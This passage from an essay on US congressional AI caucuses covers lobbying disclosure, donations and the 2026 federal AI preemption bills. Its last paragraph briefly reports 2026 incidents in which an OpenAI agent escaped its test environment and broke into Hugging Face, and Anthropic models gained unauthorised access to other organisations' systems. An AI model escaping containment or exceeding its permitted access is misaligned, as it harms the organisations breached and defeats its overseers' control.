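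Supporters reply that universities already depend on these companies. Without NAIRR, a researcher who needs a lot of computing has to win credits from a company, work with one or choose a smaller question. A public body that allocates computing on scientific merit would at least spare the researcher from asking a company directly. It could also bargain with several suppliers at once.

Both sides have a point, and which is closer to right depends largely on how NAIRR gets its computing. The supporters are right if it mainly owns machines at university centres. The choice of San Diego and Texas to run the operations centre helps their case, since both have long run public supercomputers. But if NAIRR mainly hands out donated credits, the critics are closer to the truth, because donors can lose interest and stop giving.

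Donated computing is most awkward for safety research. One of NAIRR's stated purposes is to support the testing of AI systems, so a researcher might have to use a company's donated computing to look for dangerous flaws in that company's model. The 2025 bill calls for guidance on scientific integrity and confidential ways to report breaches of it, but it does not stop donors from supplying the computing for tests of their own products.

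### How much came through the caucus?

Most of the bill's substance came from outside the House caucus. Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, who then led Stanford's AI institute, called for a national research cloud in early 2020, and Eshoo represented the area around Stanford. The task force then worked out a plan, and the CREATE AI Act would put many of its recommendations into law, according to Barnabi. The bill had its own sponsors in the Senate, including Heinrich and Rounds, who chair the Senate AI Caucus. Eshoo would very likely have introduced a similar bill even if the House caucus had not existed.

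SeedAI's work on NAIRR with the caucus and the task force is the best evidence of outside influence through the caucus. But SeedAI did not exist when Congress created the task force, so it cannot have started the process. It also did not get its clearest request, which was Carson's call for the full $2.6 billion up front and outside the normal budget process, as Congress had done for semiconductors. He thought even that was probably too little. The bill that Obernolte and Beyer introduced in 2025 authorised no amount.

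The donations clause is the change most obviously useful to companies, but the sponsors had a reason to include it even without lobbying. They wanted a cheaper bill while the administration was cutting spending. Companies were already contributing to the pilot, so they did not need the clause to contribute.

The caucus probably helped the bill politically. It gave Eshoo three co-sponsors who already worked with her on AI, two of them Republicans, and McCaul said he was proud to join his "AI Caucus colleagues" on the bill. When Eshoo left Congress, Obernolte and Beyer took over the bill. Obernolte was better placed than Eshoo had been because he belonged to the majority party and sat on the Science Committee. However, he has a graduate degree in AI and might have taken up the bill without the caucus. The caucus's leaders have also not stayed fully united on the bill. As of September 2026,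 the 2025 version had 35 sponsors, including Doris Matsui but not McCaul.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have since drafted a broader federal AI bill that would make NAIRR permanent and override many state AI laws, according to Roll Call. A member who wants NAIRR but dislikes overriding state laws would have to vote for both or against both.

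## Lobbying around the caucus's leaders and the fight over a federal AI law

Obernolte and Trahan's draft would preempt, or override, state laws on AI. This was what large technology companies wanted most from Congress in 2025 and 2026. More than 100 AI bills became law across 38 states in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes to automated hiring, according to *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026). A company that sells the same model everywhere would prefer a single, lenient set of rules.

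The caucus seems to have mattered little in the fight over a federal AI law, where it should have mattered if it were a major route for corporate influence. Obernolte led the effort, but none of the caucus's other three leaders sponsored his bill, and companies had many other ways to reach Congress.

### What lobbying reports show

Lobbyists must file a public report every quarter. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) says the report must name the lobbyists, the chambers or agencies they contacted, and the specific issues they worked on, including bill numbers. The instructions for the form, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Page Two*, tell lobbyists to enter the House of Representatives "rather than the individual office". A filing can therefore show that a company lobbied the House on preemption, but not whether its lobbyist met Obernolte or any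 other member.

Under the guidance, staff of a caucus that serves members of Congress are treated as officials, so a conversation with them can count as lobbying. The report would still name only the chamber. A lobbyist could mention the caucus in the description of issues, but the form does not require this, so a filing that omits the caucus is not evidence that the company ignored it.

The rules also miss people who lobby only occasionally. Someone counts as a lobbyist for a client only if they make more than one contact and lobbying takes up at least 20 per cent of their time working for that client over three months. A registered company whose chief executive flies to Washington for one meeting must include the cost in its expenses, but it need not name the executive. Austin Carson's lobbying at SeedAI, by his own estimate, falls far below the 20 per cent threshold. Speakers at caucus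 events include executives and heads of nonprofits.

Filings are more useful for measuring the scale of lobbying. *Generative Influence*, a study by the consumer group Public Citizen, found that more than 3,500 people lobbied on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists and more than six for every member of Congress. The count includes anyone who reported AI work even once, so AI was probably a small part of the work for many of them.

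Filings can also show lobbyists' past government jobs, because new lobbyists must list government posts they held in the previous 20 years. Tony Samp, the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus, went on to lead AI policy at DLA Piper, which lobbies for OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. Samp worked for the Senate caucus, but an aide to the House caucus could make the same move.

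### Donations

A 2018 commentary in The Washington Times suggested that the House caucus's members were well placed to push policies that would enrich them, and pointed to their donors. Using figures from OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, it reported that Derek Kilmer received $19,200 from Microsoft in 2017 and 2018, and that John Delaney received $70,600 from JPMorgan Chase between 2011 and 2018.

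These figures prove very little. Microsoft is based in Kilmer's home state of Washington. Delaney's donation figures mostly cover the period before the caucus's 2017 relaunch. He had also run finance companies before entering Congress, so support from a bank is not surprising. The column counted JPMorgan as an AI interest because it uses AI, but most large companies would now meet that standard.

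A better test would compare Kilmer with similar Democrats from Washington State who did not join the caucus, and check whether his donations from technology companies rose after he joined. A rise would still be hard to interpret, since donors may prefer members who already agree with them, as lobbyists do in Hall and Deardorff's theory. Donations to the current leaders are also hard to interpret. Obernolte, for example, is a Californian on a committee that handles technology bills, so technology companies would have reasons to donate to him even if the caucus did not exist.

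### How Obernolte found a Democratic partner

Obernolte was the obvious Republican to write a federal AI law after he chaired the House AI task force in 2024. The Federal Bar Association later noted that Congress had not yet acted on most of the recommendations from its AI task forces. It also counted 100 members in the House and Senate AI caucuses, so membership was not unusual.

In 2025 Obernolte supported a moratorium on state AI laws. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), it would have blocked every state law aimed specifically at AI and put "essentially nothing" in their place. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1 that July. Congress later removed a similar provision from the annual defence bill, according to *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a coalition letter published by the advertising watchdog Check My Ads. ITI, which had helped launch the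 caucus's briefings in 2017, also supported preempting state AI laws. Its chief executive, Jason Oxman, urged President Trump and Congress to adopt a national standard, according to MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'*.

The caucus was poorly placed to campaign for any of this because its leaders disagreed about AI policy. In July 2025 its Democrats put out a statement against the Trump administration's AI plan.

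Bullock reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. He already shared the caucus's leadership with two Democrats, Don Beyer and Doris Matsui, but Lori Trahan was the one who agreed. Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* that she and Obernolte both sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee's subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade. Trahan wrote that her motive was Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find security flaws. Their committee work and the news about Mythos explain the partnership better than the caucus does.

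### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before introducing a bill. Four other members backed it: Scott Franklin, Suhas Subramanyam, Erin Houchin and Scott Peters. None of these four led the caucus. By contrast, the caucus's four officers in 2023 introduced the CREATE AI Act together that year.

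The draft would have put a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use AI. According to a document from Trahan's office cited in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the blocked laws would have included a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, and laws on the safety of advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois.

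In return, the draft would have required companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and undergo outside audits twice a year. It defined catastrophic risks as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would have licensed the auditors and received $100 million a year. Zweifel-Keegan notes that fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, while the state laws cap the total at between $1 million and $3 million. But neither the auditors nor the government could have stopped a company from releasing a model.

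ITI and its members had lobbied for voluntary safety standards and limits on liability, according to Shaw, but the draft had compulsory audits and heavier fines. ITI praised the draft anyway, and Oxman looked forward to working with Congress "to advance preemptive federal AI legislation". TechNet, another technology trade group, also welcomed it. NetChoice, a third, objected that the "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). ITI's reaction suggests it wanted preemption enough to negotiate over rules it disliked.

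Critics objected most to preemption. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. States would be unable to respond to new harms while Congress, which had passed little on AI, did nothing. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The leaders of two trade unions gave the draft a "hard no", and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter".

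Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, who led the House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, declined to support the draft. They said in the commission's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it did "not meet the enormity of the moment".

Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI safety, thought it was the best federal plan so far but would do more harm than good as written. He argued that states lack the capacity to run a serious audit system. Under the Illinois law, companies choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors an incentive to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest. But no existing preemption law uses the plan's phrase "specifically regulating", and Bullock expected courts to read it as covering more than the three state safety laws. He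 would have accepted a bill that replaced only those laws with stronger federal versions. That seems a fair standard, because the public would get something in return for each protection it lost.

### The FRONTIER Act

The same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft.

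| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | AI safety, cybersecurity, jobs, education and research, including NAIRR | Oversight of the most advanced AI models |
| State laws blocked | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI |
| Developers covered | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Tiers based on size, with coverage tied to research spending |
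| Outside audits | Twice a year | Required |
| Highest daily fine per violation | $1 million | $10 million, for breaking an emergency order |

The new preemption clause is close to what Bullock wanted. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says the clause "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". Peters credited advice from "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan introduce bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Sponsors often say they listened, but this bill did move towards the critics, who had made their case publicly in response to an open request for comments.

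The FRONTIER Act would also let the government restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the government would have to justify its order. Federal officials could not restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. AI companies had a recent reason to want that limit on federal power. On 12 June the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from public use, according to Bullock.

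The House sent the bill to two of Obernolte's committees, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September. After more than a year of lobbying, the companies still did not have the federal law they wanted. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

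### Access without the caucus

In late May 2026 the ITI Institute, a nonprofit arm of ITI, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. The aides met executives from companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. House rules bar private groups from supporting the caucus itself, but the trip gave companies far more time with aides than a caucus briefing would.

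Those who went, according to Shaw, included senior lawyers from the Energy and Commerce subcommittee that oversees AI and an aide to Tom Emmer, the House majority whip, who is responsible for rounding up Republican votes. The legislative directors for Lieu and Foushee also went. A company that wants a bill to pass has good reason to meet these people, since they can help amend it, find votes for it or win Democratic support.

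The trip is good evidence that the companies had access to congressional aides, but weak evidence that they influenced policy. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft four days after the aides returned, so they must have written most of its 269 pages before the trip. Lieu and Foushee opposed it the same day, even though their aides had just spent time with companies that wanted preemption. The trip may still have affected later negotiations, especially through the committee's lawyers.

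In April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to House Homeland Security Committee staff on models that could find and exploit security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, as well as the White House. Anthropic said it briefed congressional staff regularly. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, was also holding private meetings with technology executives and discussing that work with Obernolte. Obernolte, one of the caucus's leaders, could therefore learn what companies told Garbarino without a caucus event.

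These briefings had a clear public purpose, because Congress needed to know what the models could do and the companies knew the most about them. The information did not necessarily help the companies avoid regulation. For example, news of Mythos's abilities persuaded Trahan to support a bill requiring audits.

Trade associations can also hold events that look much like caucus briefings. On 16 July 2026 the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, invited congressional staff to lunch in the Rayburn House Office Building. The speakers for the alliance's *AI for Government Efficiency* (2026) came from ServiceNow, Docusign, Salesforce and OpenAI, which sent its head of government sales. The invitation named no caucus as a partner and said the event complied with congressional gift rules.

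### The safety caucus

Beyer launched the safety caucus in November 2026 with George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. He has described the older caucus as "educational", in contrast to the new one's work on policy. According to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026), the new group will develop legislative proposals and endorse existing bipartisan bills, and it plans to give members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute.

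Twenty-six founding members, 19 Democrats and seven Republicans, joined the three chairs. Obernolte and Matsui are among the 26, so three of the older caucus's four leaders belong to both groups. The exception, Michael McCaul, is about to leave Congress.

The founding members also include people from both sides of the preemption fight. Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer, who had refused to support the June draft, are members alongside Obernolte, Trahan, Peters and Subramanyam. The caucus could broker a compromise on state laws, or it could avoid the subject to keep its members together. The launch statement does not mention state laws.

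Technology companies will have access to this caucus too, because it plans to bring in AI developers, technical experts and government officials to brief members and staff after serious AI incidents. The launch statement gives two examples from 2026: an experimental OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and three cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. After such an incident, the developer usually has the best records of what happened and the strongest reason to play it down. Members will need independent experts who have seen enough of the evidence to challenge the company's account.
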